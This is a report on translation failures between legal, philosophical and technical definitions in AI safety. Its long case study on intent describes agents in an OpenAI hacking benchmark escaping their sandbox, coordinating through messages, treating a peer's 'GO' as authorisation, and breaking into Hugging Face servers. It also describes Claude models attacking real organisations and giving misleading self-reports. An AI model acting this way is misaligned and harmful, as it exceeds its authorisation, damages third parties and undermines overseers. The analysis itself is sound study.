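# Translation failures between legal, philosophical and technical definitions in AI safety

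## How law, philosophy and machine learning define their terms

Lawyers, philosophers and machine-learning researchers use many of the same words, including intent, deception, harm, explanation and consent. In AI safety, legislators take phrases from laboratory research, and programmers write formulas for legal and moral ideas. But each field has its own test for when a word applies, so a sentence can be true by one field's test and false by another's, even if nobody has made a mistake in their own subject.

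A translation failure happens when someone uses a definition from one field in another as if it meant the same thing there, and a decision, rule or finding goes wrong as a result. Fields often define the same word differently without causing any harm, and those differences are not translation failures.

Three laws come up repeatedly in this area. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's law on personal data and has applied since 2018. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties for AI systems according to how risky their use is. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers (companies that train a model using more than a set amount of computation) to report to the state certain dangerous events, which the statute calls "critical safety incidents".

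### What a definition is for

A legal definition attaches consequences to facts. Once a court finds that a payment was income, tax is due on it. Because money and liberty depend on the classification, judges interpret the words in light of the rule's purpose, broadening or narrowing their meaning to fit it. In 1958 the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller argued over a rule that bars vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but few judges would apply it to an army truck mounted on a pedestal as a war memorial, even though the truck fits any dictionary definition of a vehicle.

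The text of a statute is only part of a legal definition, and outsiders can easily miss the rest. *Computational Law and Epistemic Trespassing* (Lawsky 2023) describes a post on a popular philosophy blog about a subsection of the US tax code and a proposed amendment to it. The subsection was short and used no hard words. The philosopher who wrote the post misread both the subsection and the amendment, then got the corrections wrong, and reached a roughly right account only with the help of a newspaper article. The commenters, one of whom tried predicate logic, did no better. Lawsky argues that skill with difficult texts was not enough because understanding a legal rule includes understanding how and why it came about.

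Philosophers usually test a definition by looking for a counterexample, either a case that meets the definition but plainly is not an example of the term, or one that plainly is an example but does not meet the definition. One old definition holds that to lie is to assert what you believe to be false, intending to deceive. Philosophers challenge it with the case of a student who has cheated and whose dean knows it. The student knows that the dean knows, but denies cheating anyway because the dean punishes only those who confess. The student has no hope of deceiving anyone, yet still seems to be lying. Philosophers can leave the definition unsettled because no one is fined or imprisoned over it, whereas a judge has to decide the dispute before the court.

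A machine-learning definition must yield a number or a label. Researchers cannot train a model to avoid harmful answers, or rank two models by how often they give them, until someone has decided which answers count as harmful. They might use a list of banned topics, the votes of paid raters or the verdict of a second model. The definition is usually built into a benchmark, which is a dataset with a rule for scoring. Two teams who score the same outputs should get about the same figure, but they lose a judge's freedom to consider purpose. A simple classifier for vehicles will flag the war memorial every time unless its author anticipated memorials. Using a language model to do the scoring restores some of that freedom, but it also raises the question of whose purposes the model applies.

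The table gives one common test per field for each of the five words. All three fields have rival versions.

| Term | Law | Philosophy | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Acting with the purpose of bringing about a result, or (for many offences) knowing it will follow | An aim or plan that guides what a person does | An outcome on which the system's choice depends, according to a causal model |
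| Deception | In US consumer law, a claim or omission likely to mislead a reasonable customer on a point that matters | Intentionally causing someone to believe something false | A score for outputs that contradict what the model otherwise represents as true |
| Harm | An injury of a kind that courts recognise and can trace to the defendant | On a leading account, being worse off than one would otherwise have been | Content in a prohibited category, or a loss relative to a chosen baseline |
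| Explanation | Information that lets a person understand and challenge a decision | An answer to a "why" question, often one that names causes | Scores for each input, or the smallest change of input that would alter the output |
| Consent | Under the GDPR, a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous agreement | An act that makes permissible what would otherwise wrong the person | A recorded setting, licence or opt-out signal |

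### Operational definitions and construct validity

Most entries in the last column are operational definitions, which specify how to measure or test for a thing. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) gives a simple example. Socioeconomic status is a person's social and economic position relative to others, and nobody can observe it directly. A researcher can use income as a proxy and write *s = i*, where *s* is status and *i* is income. The equation can be used immediately, but it assigns a low status to an artist with a large fortune and a small income.

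Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the concept it is named after. Income has some validity as a measure of status, since high earners tend to have high status. Jacobs and Wallach assess validity by asking whether a measure covers the whole concept, whether it agrees with good measures of the same concept, whether it differs from measures of other concepts, and what happens when people act on it. Agreement with other measures can be misleading. COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending, so it includes false arrests and misses crimes that lead to no arrest. Other risk tools that rely on arrests would probably agree with COMPAS, which would hide this problem.

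Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluating generative AI is a measurement problem like those social scientists have long faced, and separate two steps that machine-learning researchers tend to merge. Suppose a company wants to know how often its chatbot demeans social groups. Someone first has to turn that broad idea into an explicit definition, for instance by choosing the groups and listing patterns of language such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. Someone then writes instructions for raters and a scoring rule. A lawyer or a member of one of the groups can help debate the definition without reading any code. If the developers skip that first step, they still make the same choices, but in the scoring rule, where few outsiders will find them.

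Developers of language-model benchmarks fairly often give no evidence that their tests measure what they are meant to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 expert reviewers read 445 papers published up to 2024 that introduced such benchmarks. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were of terms with no agreed meaning, such as "harmlessness". Only 53% offered any evidence of construct validity. These percentages are rough, because coding the papers involved judgement and two reviewers reading the same paper reached only moderate agreement.

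For *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, set aside eight benchmarks with technical problems, and compared how the remaining 48 ranked the models. If two benchmarks both measure bias, a model that does well on one should do well on the other. Rankings mostly agreed between benchmarks with the same capability label, such as reasoning. But correlations were often near zero or negative between benchmarks with the same safety label (bias, refusing dangerous requests, or detecting unsafe content). Desai and colleagues do not infer that the safety benchmarks are badly made, since "bias" may cover several largely unrelated things. Even so, a reader cannot substitute one bias score for another.

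The strongest example is BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark. One item states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there is not enough information to tell. A model may pick John because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. The ranking of models by BBQ accuracy followed their ranking on reasoning benchmarks more closely than their ranking on other bias benchmarks. Companies that release commercial models often report BBQ accuracy as their only figure for bias. By contrast, a benchmark for over-refusal, the habit of declining harmless requests, matched its own label far better than any capability label.

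### Causal models

Claims about harm and intent often turn on what would have happened otherwise, and a measurement alone cannot settle that. A causal model is a set of variables and equations from which one can work out what would have happened had one of the variables been different. Take an invented hospital, where *S* is 1 for a severe illness and 0 for a mild one, *T* is 1 if the doctor gives a drug and 0 if not, and *R* is the number of days to recovery:

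*T = S*

*R = 5 + 10S − 4T*

The doctor gives the drug to severe cases only. In the hospital's records, patients on the drug will take 11 days to recover and the others 5, so a program that predicts recovery time only from whether a patient took the drug will associate it with six extra days. The drug's effect on a severely ill patient can be found by replacing the first equation with *T = 0*, keeping *S* at 1, and computing *R* again. This gives 15 days, so the drug shortened the patient's recovery by four days.

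Courts ask whether an injury would have occurred but for the defendant's act, and many philosophers analyse harm by the same comparison. The equations in technical definitions make a similar comparison, but they don't determine which alternative to use. Suppose a doctor gives a patient a drug that saves four days when an available drug would have saved seven. The patient is four days better off than with no treatment, but three days worse off than with the better drug. In a lawsuit, the choice of baseline would depend on what the doctor owed the patient. A programmer who needs a number for harm has to choose the baseline, and people who later read the number may not know that a choice was made.

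### Cooperation without agreement

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne uses the term "epistemic trespassing" for what experts do when they pass confident judgement in a field where they lack competence. Ballantyne accepts that experts may investigate another field's questions, but objects to the confidence. Lawsky applies the idea to computer scientists who write about law, and to lawyers who defer to them. Lawsky also observes that people can enact the conclusion of a simplified legal model even if the model is wrong, whereas a machine based on a wrong physical model does not work. This difference helps explain why translation errors can last.

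Sociologists and historians of science have been more struck by how well people cooperate across such gaps. Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, studied a zoology museum in Berkeley where professors, amateur collectors and administrators worked together despite having different aims. They used the term "boundary object" for something, such as a species of bird, that each group can adapt to its own needs while all of them still recognise it as the same thing. Galison, in *Trading with the Enemy*, calls the place where such groups deal with each other a trading zone. Two people swapping a salt shaker for a statuette need to agree only that the trade is acceptable, even if the statuette is a religious object to one and an ornament to the other.

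On this view, a court, a philosophy seminar and a software team can each define a word like "harm" differently and still use it well, as long as each knows that the others share only part of its meaning. The danger is that one field will borrow a term from another and assume that it is used the same way in both.

### How differently people define "AI"

Complaints that the professions talk past one another have rested largely on anecdote. In *Emerging Technology's Language Wars* (*Journal of Law & Innovation*), Reyes (2023) sought stronger evidence for AI in criminal justice, where researchers, legislators, engineers, judges and the public use the same words as different terms of art. Reyes used corpus linguistics, which examines how words occur across large collections of text, and found conflicts of values embedded in the competing definitions. In a companion essay on smart contracts, a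 term from blockchain technology, Reyes suggests that the method may work better for catching an ambiguity before it enters the law than for resolving one afterwards. This limit seems sensible, because a corpus can establish that two professions use a word differently, but showing that somebody acted on the wrong meaning requires other evidence, usually the record of a particular decision.

Criminal justice still has no settled definition of AI. The Council on Criminal Justice's *AI Taxonomy* (2026) reports "limited shared understanding" of how the tools work and where agencies deploy them, and it classifies them by what they do in the justice process. Part of the difficulty is that there is no clear minimum a system must meet to count as AI. *Demystifying AI in Criminal Justice* (2025) points out that police forces, courts and prisons have used computers for decades for payroll, crime maps,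 sentencing guidelines and risk assessments, and that anyone can now relabel those systems as AI.

*Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2019) compared two surveys of AI researchers, with 98 and 86 respondents, with 40 policy documents. It sorted definitions by a textbook distinction between systems that think or act like humans and systems that reason or perform correctly by some stated standard. In the second survey, 65% of the researchers preferred an example of the latter kind, while 57% of the definitions in the policy documents compared AI to humans. Fifteen of the 40 documents made recommendations about AI without defining it. The comparison is limited because only 18 researchers wrote their own definition, and because the documents came from companies and campaign groups as well as governments, which makes them an imperfect guide to what legislators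 think.

The survey also asked about particular machines, and four in five researchers agreed that automated licence-plate readers are AI. Krafft and colleagues report that city employees in earlier fieldwork had not counted them as AI. If those employees had to decide which of their systems fell under a new AI rule, they might well leave out the plate readers.

Broad definitions also cause problems. In 2017 New York's city council created a task force on the city's use of automated decision systems. According to O'Shaughnessy (2022), in *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI*, one agency objected that the definition might include spreadsheet formulas. By the end of its eighteen-month term, the task force had narrowed its goal from addressing how the city used such systems to defining which ones should be subject to oversight.

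Even a careful compromise on a definition can quickly become outdated. Krafft and colleagues recommended the OECD's definition, which covers machines that make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions", and thought it broad enough for present and future systems. Three years later, O'Shaughnessy noted that this wording arguably left out systems that generate text and images, and that EU drafters had added "content" to their version.

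### Four kinds of failure, and the evidence for them

The failures in the eight cases fall into four kinds, a classification made for this report. A single case can show more than one kind.

People sometimes treat one part of a concept as the whole concept. Many US health systems use software to choose which patients with complex illnesses get extra help, and the software treats the cost of a person's care as a measure of how much care the person needs. But cost depends on access to doctors as well as on illness. Jacobs and Wallach discuss an audit of one such model by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, in which only 18% of the patients picked for extra help were Black. Black patients' past care had cost less than that of white patients with comparable needs.

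Translating a legal definition into software sometimes drops a condition. Britain's Universal Credit system adjusts benefits to a claimant's monthly income, which its software calculated by adding up the wages received within a rolling one-month window. A claimant who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, because the calculation did not account for which month each payment was for.

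People can also keep relying on a word's usual meaning after a technical test has given it a different one. A good "bias" score on a model's release sheet reassures readers because of what the word means in ordinary speech and discrimination law, even when the score partly reflects reasoning skill. Similarly, if a paper defines "deception" narrowly and the word is then repeated in a courtroom or newspaper, people may assign blame or liability based on its broader meaning.

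People use valid measures outside the settings they were designed for. Standing height, for example, is useful in a clinic but not for fitting a desk to a person in a wheelchair. Wallach and colleagues conclude that users must check a measure's validity in every new context. This step is easy to forget when the measure has official status, as the four-fifths rule of US employment agencies does.

Evidence that a definition misled someone has to identify a person or body that relied on the borrowed definition, a decision, rule or finding that followed, and some reason to think the result would have differed under the original definition. Judgments, regulators' orders, corrections and retractions can supply this evidence, as can experiments that record what readers infer from the wording. If all three elements are present, it is fair to write that the divergence demonstrably misled someone.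 If the reliance is documented but its effect on the outcome is inferred or disputed, the claim is only partly demonstrated. Differing definitions alone don't show that anyone was misled, and a critic's warning that a term could mislead people, however plausible, establishes only a risk.

By that standard, the health-care software clearly qualifies as a translation failure, because the audit connects the measure to the patients it selected and to their health. Companies publish the BBQ score, but Desai and colleagues identify no buyer or regulator who chose wrongly because of it, so it is only a risk so far. New York's task force lost much of its time to a definition, but its case is not a translation failure because nobody there acted on the wrong one.

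## Intent: the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's models

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers. The main US law against hacking applies only to people who access a computer intentionally. Nobody at OpenAI told the models to enter Hugging Face's systems, and a court cannot try a model. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists all have tests for intent, and those tests give different results in this case.

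### What happened

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark on which AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) must find and exploit weaknesses in software. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off safeguards used in its public products. The agents ran in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) with no direct internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed with one another during the intrusion came from those 198.

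OpenAI had not meant the agents to talk to one another, but they found a way to leave messages. From 8 July some agents reached the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 servers there and copied four private code repositories. An internal research model did most of this, though agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

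Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack by an autonomous AI system whose owner the company did not know. Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring had detected the attack, its log held more than 17,000 events, and it had reported the attack to law enforcement. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert only on 19 July. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face the next day to revoke some credentials, learned that it had already done so, and realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

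There were earlier signs. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent leaving messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised there was no need to stop the run. After an outage in early July, OpenAI took the affected service offline, made repairs, and resumed testing on 7 July. According to its report, the leaders handling the outage did not understand the significance of the agents' messages.

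OpenAI first said publicly that the models had broken in to get the benchmark's solutions (OpenAI, 2026). Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, later examined the agents' written reasoning at OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Many already had the answers they needed but wrongly believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

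Wijk and colleagues also found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, but joined because they expected it to help the group and were inclined to help their peers. One agent wrote that the access was "arguably unauthorized". Another waited until a peer posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation. Some agents refused to take part.

### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which Anthropic published on 30 July, reports three incidents in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The instructions said that the models had no internet access, but a set-up error had left the connection open. In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked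 the real company in four runs. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. In the third, an internal research model broke into another company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic at first judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had mostly believed they were in a simulation. On 9 September it withdrew that account and added a fourth incident, from January. It now called the models' behaviour misaligned, saying they had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on and had been willing to cause harm to complete the task. But it found no attempt to conceal anything, no coordination between agents, and no goal beyond the exercise.

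Part of the evidence came from showing fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same information the original had received, one piece at a time and without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79% of it to be evidence of real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly stated this in its reasoning only about 1% of the time. Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements about them.

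### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

Mens rea is the state of mind that a crime requires. The Model Penal Code, a template that many American states have drawn on since 1962, divides it into four levels. People act with purpose if they consciously aim to cause a result, and with knowledge if they are aware that their conduct is practically certain to cause it. They are reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustified risk, and negligent if they should have been aware of such a risk but were not.

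The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, punishes anyone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorization and obtains information from it. In 1986 Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" to spare people who stray into someone else's files by mistake. Another clause covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and recklessly causes damage as a result.

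The best-known case on these words is *United States v. Morris* (1991). In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that spread by itself from computer to computer. He wanted to expose weak security and tried to limit how fast the program copied itself, but he misjudged the rate, and machines at universities and military sites crashed. Morris argued that the government had to prove he intended to cause the damage as well as to gain access. The appeals court upheld his conviction because the law at the time required intent only for the access.

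*AI Gone Rogue*, an alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), suggests that *Morris* could support a case against an AI company. It argues that a company might be reckless if it switches off a capable model's safeguards while leaving the model some connection to outside networks. It also cites *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), in which a court allowed a claim to proceed against a carmaker whose remote software update had caused unintended damage.

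But the recklessness clause lowers the required mental state only for the damage. A prosecutor must still prove that the access was intentional. Morris meant the program to enter other people's computers, and Porsche meant its update to reach the cars, but OpenAI meant its agents to attack software inside a sandbox. To use either precedent, a prosecutor would have to persuade a court to treat the agents' decision to enter Hugging Face as OpenAI's own.

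Hugging Face would have the same problem in a civil suit under the CFAA. The act lets victims sue for damage or loss but bars such suits over negligent software design, so a complaint that OpenAI had built its sandbox badly would probably have to rely on ordinary negligence law. British prosecutors would have a similar difficulty. In *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), the London law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that the basic offence in the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires intent to secure unauthorised access. The firm sees a possible gap in the law when someone releases a system recklessly or negligently.

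### Whose intent could count

The testers intended the agents to attack the programs in the benchmark, not Hugging Face's computers. The case for recklessness is stronger, since staff had seen agents get around their restrictions and had let a run continue. In May, agents in unrelated training runs had also used strangers' Hugging Face credentials. Whether anyone at OpenAI knew of this at the time would matter a great deal, because recklessness depends on awareness of the risk.

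American prosecutors have had mixed results in pursuing the makers or keepers of dangerous things for recklessness. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* compares three cases. An Indiana jury acquitted Ford after a fire in one of its Pintos killed three people, although prosecutors argued that executives had known of the design flaw. When a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors charged the distracted backup driver but found no basis for charging the company. But a California jury convicted Marjorie Knoller after her family's dogs killed a neighbour. She had received repeated warnings, and there had been about 30 earlier incidents. OpenAI also had warnings, but many concerned its own network, and staff may not have seen them as signs of danger to other companies.

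A US corporation can be guilty of a crime committed by an employee who was acting within the scope of their job and at least partly for the company's benefit. Some courts have also combined what different employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the court held a bank responsible for what its departments knew collectively. This might help a prosecutor combine the knowledge of the team that saw the agents' messages in May with that of the leaders who resumed testing in July. But it would not establish an intention to enter Hugging Face, because no employee seems to have had one.

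Of the candidates for having intended the intrusion, only the agents plainly aimed at Hugging Face's servers. But they have no legal personality, and it is unclear which of them would count as the actor. Each of the two models ran as a number of separate agents. Some attacked, some refused, and some followed instructions from other agents, so the claim that "the model" intended the attack is too coarse even as a description of behaviour.

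### Philosophical accounts

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe treated an action as intentional if one can ask the agent "Why?" and expect a reason for acting. The same action can be intentional under one description but not another. For example, a man who doesn't know that a plank belongs to Smith may intentionally saw the plank without intentionally sawing Smith's plank. In Anthropic's cases, if Mythos 5 really took the internet for a simulation, its attack was intentional as an attack on a simulated target but not as an attack on a real one. The Hugging Face agents are harder to excuse this way, since some of them named the company and doubted their authority to be there.

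Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) ties intention to planning. Someone who intends a result looks for ways to bring it about, drops options that conflict with it and adjusts when something goes wrong. Bratman contrasts two bomber pilots. One bombs a town to kill children and so demoralise the enemy. The other bombs a munitions factory, knowing that children next door will die. If the children moved away, only the first pilot would have to change the plan.

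The Hugging Face agents behaved much like planners. They divided up the work, shared their findings and waited for one another's signals. Philosophers disagree about whether such behaviour is enough for intention. Some would attribute an intention to any system whose behaviour is best explained by one, while others would also require consciousness or an understanding of what the plan means.

The doctrine of double effect, from Catholic moral theology, uses the same distinction between the pilots to decide what is permissible. It can permit a foreseen harm that is sought neither as an end nor as a means, if the good achieved is important enough. A higher benchmark score would hardly justify damage to another company's servers. But under the doctrine that damage would still count as a side effect, while a criminal lawyer might say it was caused knowingly or recklessly.

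### A formal definition applied to the intrusion

Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner defined this distinction mathematically in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). Their definition requires a causal model, the agent's own probability estimates, its alternatives, and its utilities (numbers for how much it values each outcome).

Take a simplified version of the intrusion. *A* is 1 if an agent attacks Hugging Face and 0 if it gives up on its task. *E* is 1 if it enters the servers, *G* is 1 if it learns how the scorer works, and *D* is 1 if the servers suffer damage. The agent expects all three to follow from an attack. The utility *U* uses invented numbers, on which the agent values the information and slightly dislikes the damage:

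*E = A*

*G = E*

*D = E*

*U = 10G − 2D*

Attacking gives a utility of 8 and giving up gives 0, so the agent attacks. To test whether it attacked for the sake of a particular outcome, we fix that outcome at the value it would have after an attack, but let the agent give up. If the agent now gets a utility of at least 8, the outcome was a reason for the attack.

With *G* fixed at 1, an agent that gives up gets the information without any damage. Its utility is 10, more than the 8 it gets from attacking, so it intended to learn about the scorer. With *E* fixed at 1, an agent that gives up gets both the information and the damage, and its utility is 8, the same as for attacking. The agent therefore also intended to enter the servers, as a means. With *D* fixed at 1, an agent that gives up gets only the damage and its utility is −2, so it did not intend the damage.

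The definition also requires the set of fixed outcomes to be as small as possible. Fixing *G* and *D* together would give 8 and pass the test, but *G* passes alone, so *D* is redundant and does not count as intended. If the agent had liked the damage, with a utility of *10G + 2D*, it would have needed both outcomes fixed to match the utility of attacking, so both would count as intended. Under a further clause, if an action could have several results, the agent intends the one it most prefers.

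Hal Ashton's *Definitions of Intent Suitable for Algorithms* (2022) follows criminal law more closely. It defines direct intent for ends, a separate kind of intent for means, and "oblique" intent for side effects that the system predicts with near certainty. English law similarly allows a jury in a murder trial to find that defendants intended a death if they knew it was virtually certain to result from their act, even if they did not want it.

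The table applies these tests to the agents as though they could have a state of mind in law.

| Test | Entering the servers (a means) | Damaging them (foreseen but not sought) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Met | Not met |
| Knowledge | Met | Met if the agent thought damage practically certain |
| Recklessness | Met | Met if the agent was aware of a substantial and unjustified risk |
| Negligence | Met | Met even if the agent was unaware of a risk it should have noticed |
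| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner | Intended | Not intended |
| Ashton | Intended as a means | Obliquely intended if nearly certain |
| Double effect | Intended as a means | Not intended, but wrong without a good enough reason |

Under all these tests, the agents intended to enter the servers, and the CFAA requires intentional access. The disagreement over side effects matters less under this statute because a person who enters intentionally can be liable for reckless damage. It would matter much more if a programmer built Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition into a compliance tool that prohibited a model from intentionally causing damage. The model could then follow the rule while causing damage that it predicted with certainty as a side effect.

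A harder problem is that nobody can look up a language model's utilities. Some definitions of deception also depend on intent, so they have the same problem. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) adapts the definition of intent so that researchers can test it on behaviour. They guarantee an outcome in advance and see whether the system still acts the same way. For ExploitGym, one could tell the agents exactly what the scorer checks. If they then left Hugging Face alone, that would be good evidence that they had attacked it to get that information.

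Anthropic ran similar experiments, returning Mythos 5 to points in the original run and changing the evidence about whether the target was real. Just before the model committed to publishing the malicious software, clearer signs that the target was real raised the share of runs in which it said this might be so from about 11% to 88%. It still took actions outside the sandbox in about 45% of runs, whatever the evidence. When Anthropic stated outright that a host was on the live internet, the model never went ahead by the original route. These results suggest that the model was not aiming to harm real systems, but also that recognising it might do so did little to stop it. The edited transcripts could not fully reproduce the original conditions, and Anthropic warns that such results leave room for interpretation.

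### Intent alignment and legal intent

AI researchers often speak of "intent alignment". Paul Christiano, in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), calls an AI aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. This has little to do with mens rea, because legal intent concerns an actor's state of mind about an act or result that the law forbids, not whether the actor's aims match another person's wishes.

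A finding that a model was misaligned does not prove an offence or excuse a company. The Hugging Face agents were misaligned, because OpenAI wanted them to solve their tasks inside the sandbox, yet nobody may have had the mental state that the CFAA requires. Conversely, a model that helps a criminal break into a bank because the criminal wants it to is aligned with that user in Christiano's sense, and the user is still guilty.

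Anthropic's assessment also uses "recklessness" differently from the law. It defines the term as a propensity to keep trying to solve a task even when this could lead to harm, whereas a legal finding would require awareness of the risk. Anthropic calls Opus 4.7 reckless, but a lawyer might well call a person who made the same mistake negligent. The model knew that the company it attacked was real, but assumed that the exercise covered it and almost never questioned this. Mythos 5 fits the legal term better, because early in its run it recognised that publishing the software on the real internet would be a real attack, and then talked itself out of the concern.

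*AI's existential legal crisis* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) predicts that plaintiffs' lawyers will use AI companies' candid warnings as evidence of what the companies foresaw. A lawyer who quotes Anthropic on "recklessness" could lead a jury to think the company had admitted legal fault, when it was describing a model's tendency.

### Risky agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin accept that current AI systems do not have intentions as people do. If liability depends on intention, companies could escape it by using software for work that people used to do. Ayres and Balkin would instead judge AI by objective standards, such as reasonable care or strict liability (liability without proof of fault). The law could also presume that an actor intends the foreseeable consequences of its conduct. The people and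 companies behind the system would be responsible.

This would make the Hugging Face case much simpler. A court could ask whether OpenAI took reasonable care in testing models built to attack software, without deciding what 700 agents intended. Similarly, the jury in *Knoller* did not have to find that the dogs intended to kill. The presumption about foreseeable consequences is more controversial in criminal law, because it could treat carelessness as intent and send engineers to prison for something they had not thought of.

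Other scholars would attribute intent to the system. Gabriel Hallevy argued in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010) that a program which takes in information and acts towards a goal could satisfy the mental element of many crimes. Ashton makes a narrower case about conduct that is criminal only because of the reason for it. For example, a trader may place an order and later cancel it, but commits spoofing if they always planned to cancel. A trading program might learn to do this without being told to. If regulators refused to attribute intent to the program, they would struggle to describe what it did wrong, and its developers would struggle to forbid it.

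On compensation, Ayres and Balkin have the stronger argument, because a victim's losses don't depend on the model's aims and only people and companies can pay. Ashton's point still holds for offences like spoofing. Tests of a model's aims could also serve as evidence in a case against a company, without anyone having to treat the model as a defendant. If OpenAI's own experiments had shown that its agents would break into outside systems to improve their scores, the company could hardly have called the intrusion unforeseeable.

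### The 2026 bills and the state of the law

Congress has begun to consider both approaches. On 30 September 2026 Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, held a hearing on "rogue" agents and called for new rules. This put him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, then introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act. It would make the operators and developers of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026).

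*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), in Chinese, gives a fuller summary. The bill would amend the CFAA. A developer that knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking would be liable for failing to take reasonable precautions against it. This standard is close to negligence, and it would remove the need to show that anyone at the company meant to access the victim's computer. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would "recklessly" cause damage or loss. In 葉's wording, "recklessly" describes the agent. If the English text does the same, a court would need a test for recklessness in software, and it would reach different results under Anthropic's definition and the Model Penal Code's.

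A few days later, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026), *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risk, would impose strict liability on frontier developers for catastrophic harm. It would also rule out the defence that a model "acted on its own" or appeared to have intent.

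Choosing between reasonable care and strict liability would not settle who pays. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) notes that responsibility could fall on the model's maker, a cloud provider, the business that customised an agent or the user who gave it a task.

The Trump administration has argued that existing liability law works better than new rules. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Attorney General to prioritise CFAA cases against people who use AI to break into computers. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, doubts that existing law is enough. According to Stanciuc, Weil warns that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

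When Cohen and colleagues wrote in August, no court had ruled on how to measure intent when an AI system causes an intrusion. It appears that no one has been charged over the Hugging Face incident and that the company has not sued. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said the company saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement.

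### Has anyone been misled?

The problem with legal intent so far is a gap in the law. Congress wrote the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for human intruders, and no court or prosecutor is known to have used a philosophical or technical definition of intent to decide anything about the Hugging Face intrusion.

Public descriptions of the incident could mislead readers. OpenAI's technical report calls the models' actions "unintended", and Willison calls the attack "accidental". Both words are accurate about what OpenAI's staff intended, but a reader could conclude that the agents entered Hugging Face by mistake, which the agents' written reasoning contradicts. Delangue's remark about malice does not settle the legal question, because the CFAA's ban on unauthorised access does not require malice. There is no evidence that anyone has based a decision on these misunderstandings.

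Anthropic's July report comes closest here to a translation failure. The company used what its models wrote as a test of what they believed, then relied on the ordinary meaning of "believed" to conclude that the incidents were mainly operational failures. It changed that finding after using other tests. The reliance and the mistaken finding are both on record, but Anthropic also blamed its wish to publish quickly, so we can only infer the definition's role in the mistake. By the standard set out earlier, the case is partly demonstrated, and it concerns belief rather than legal intent.

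## Deception by a model: California's reporting duty and the research behind it

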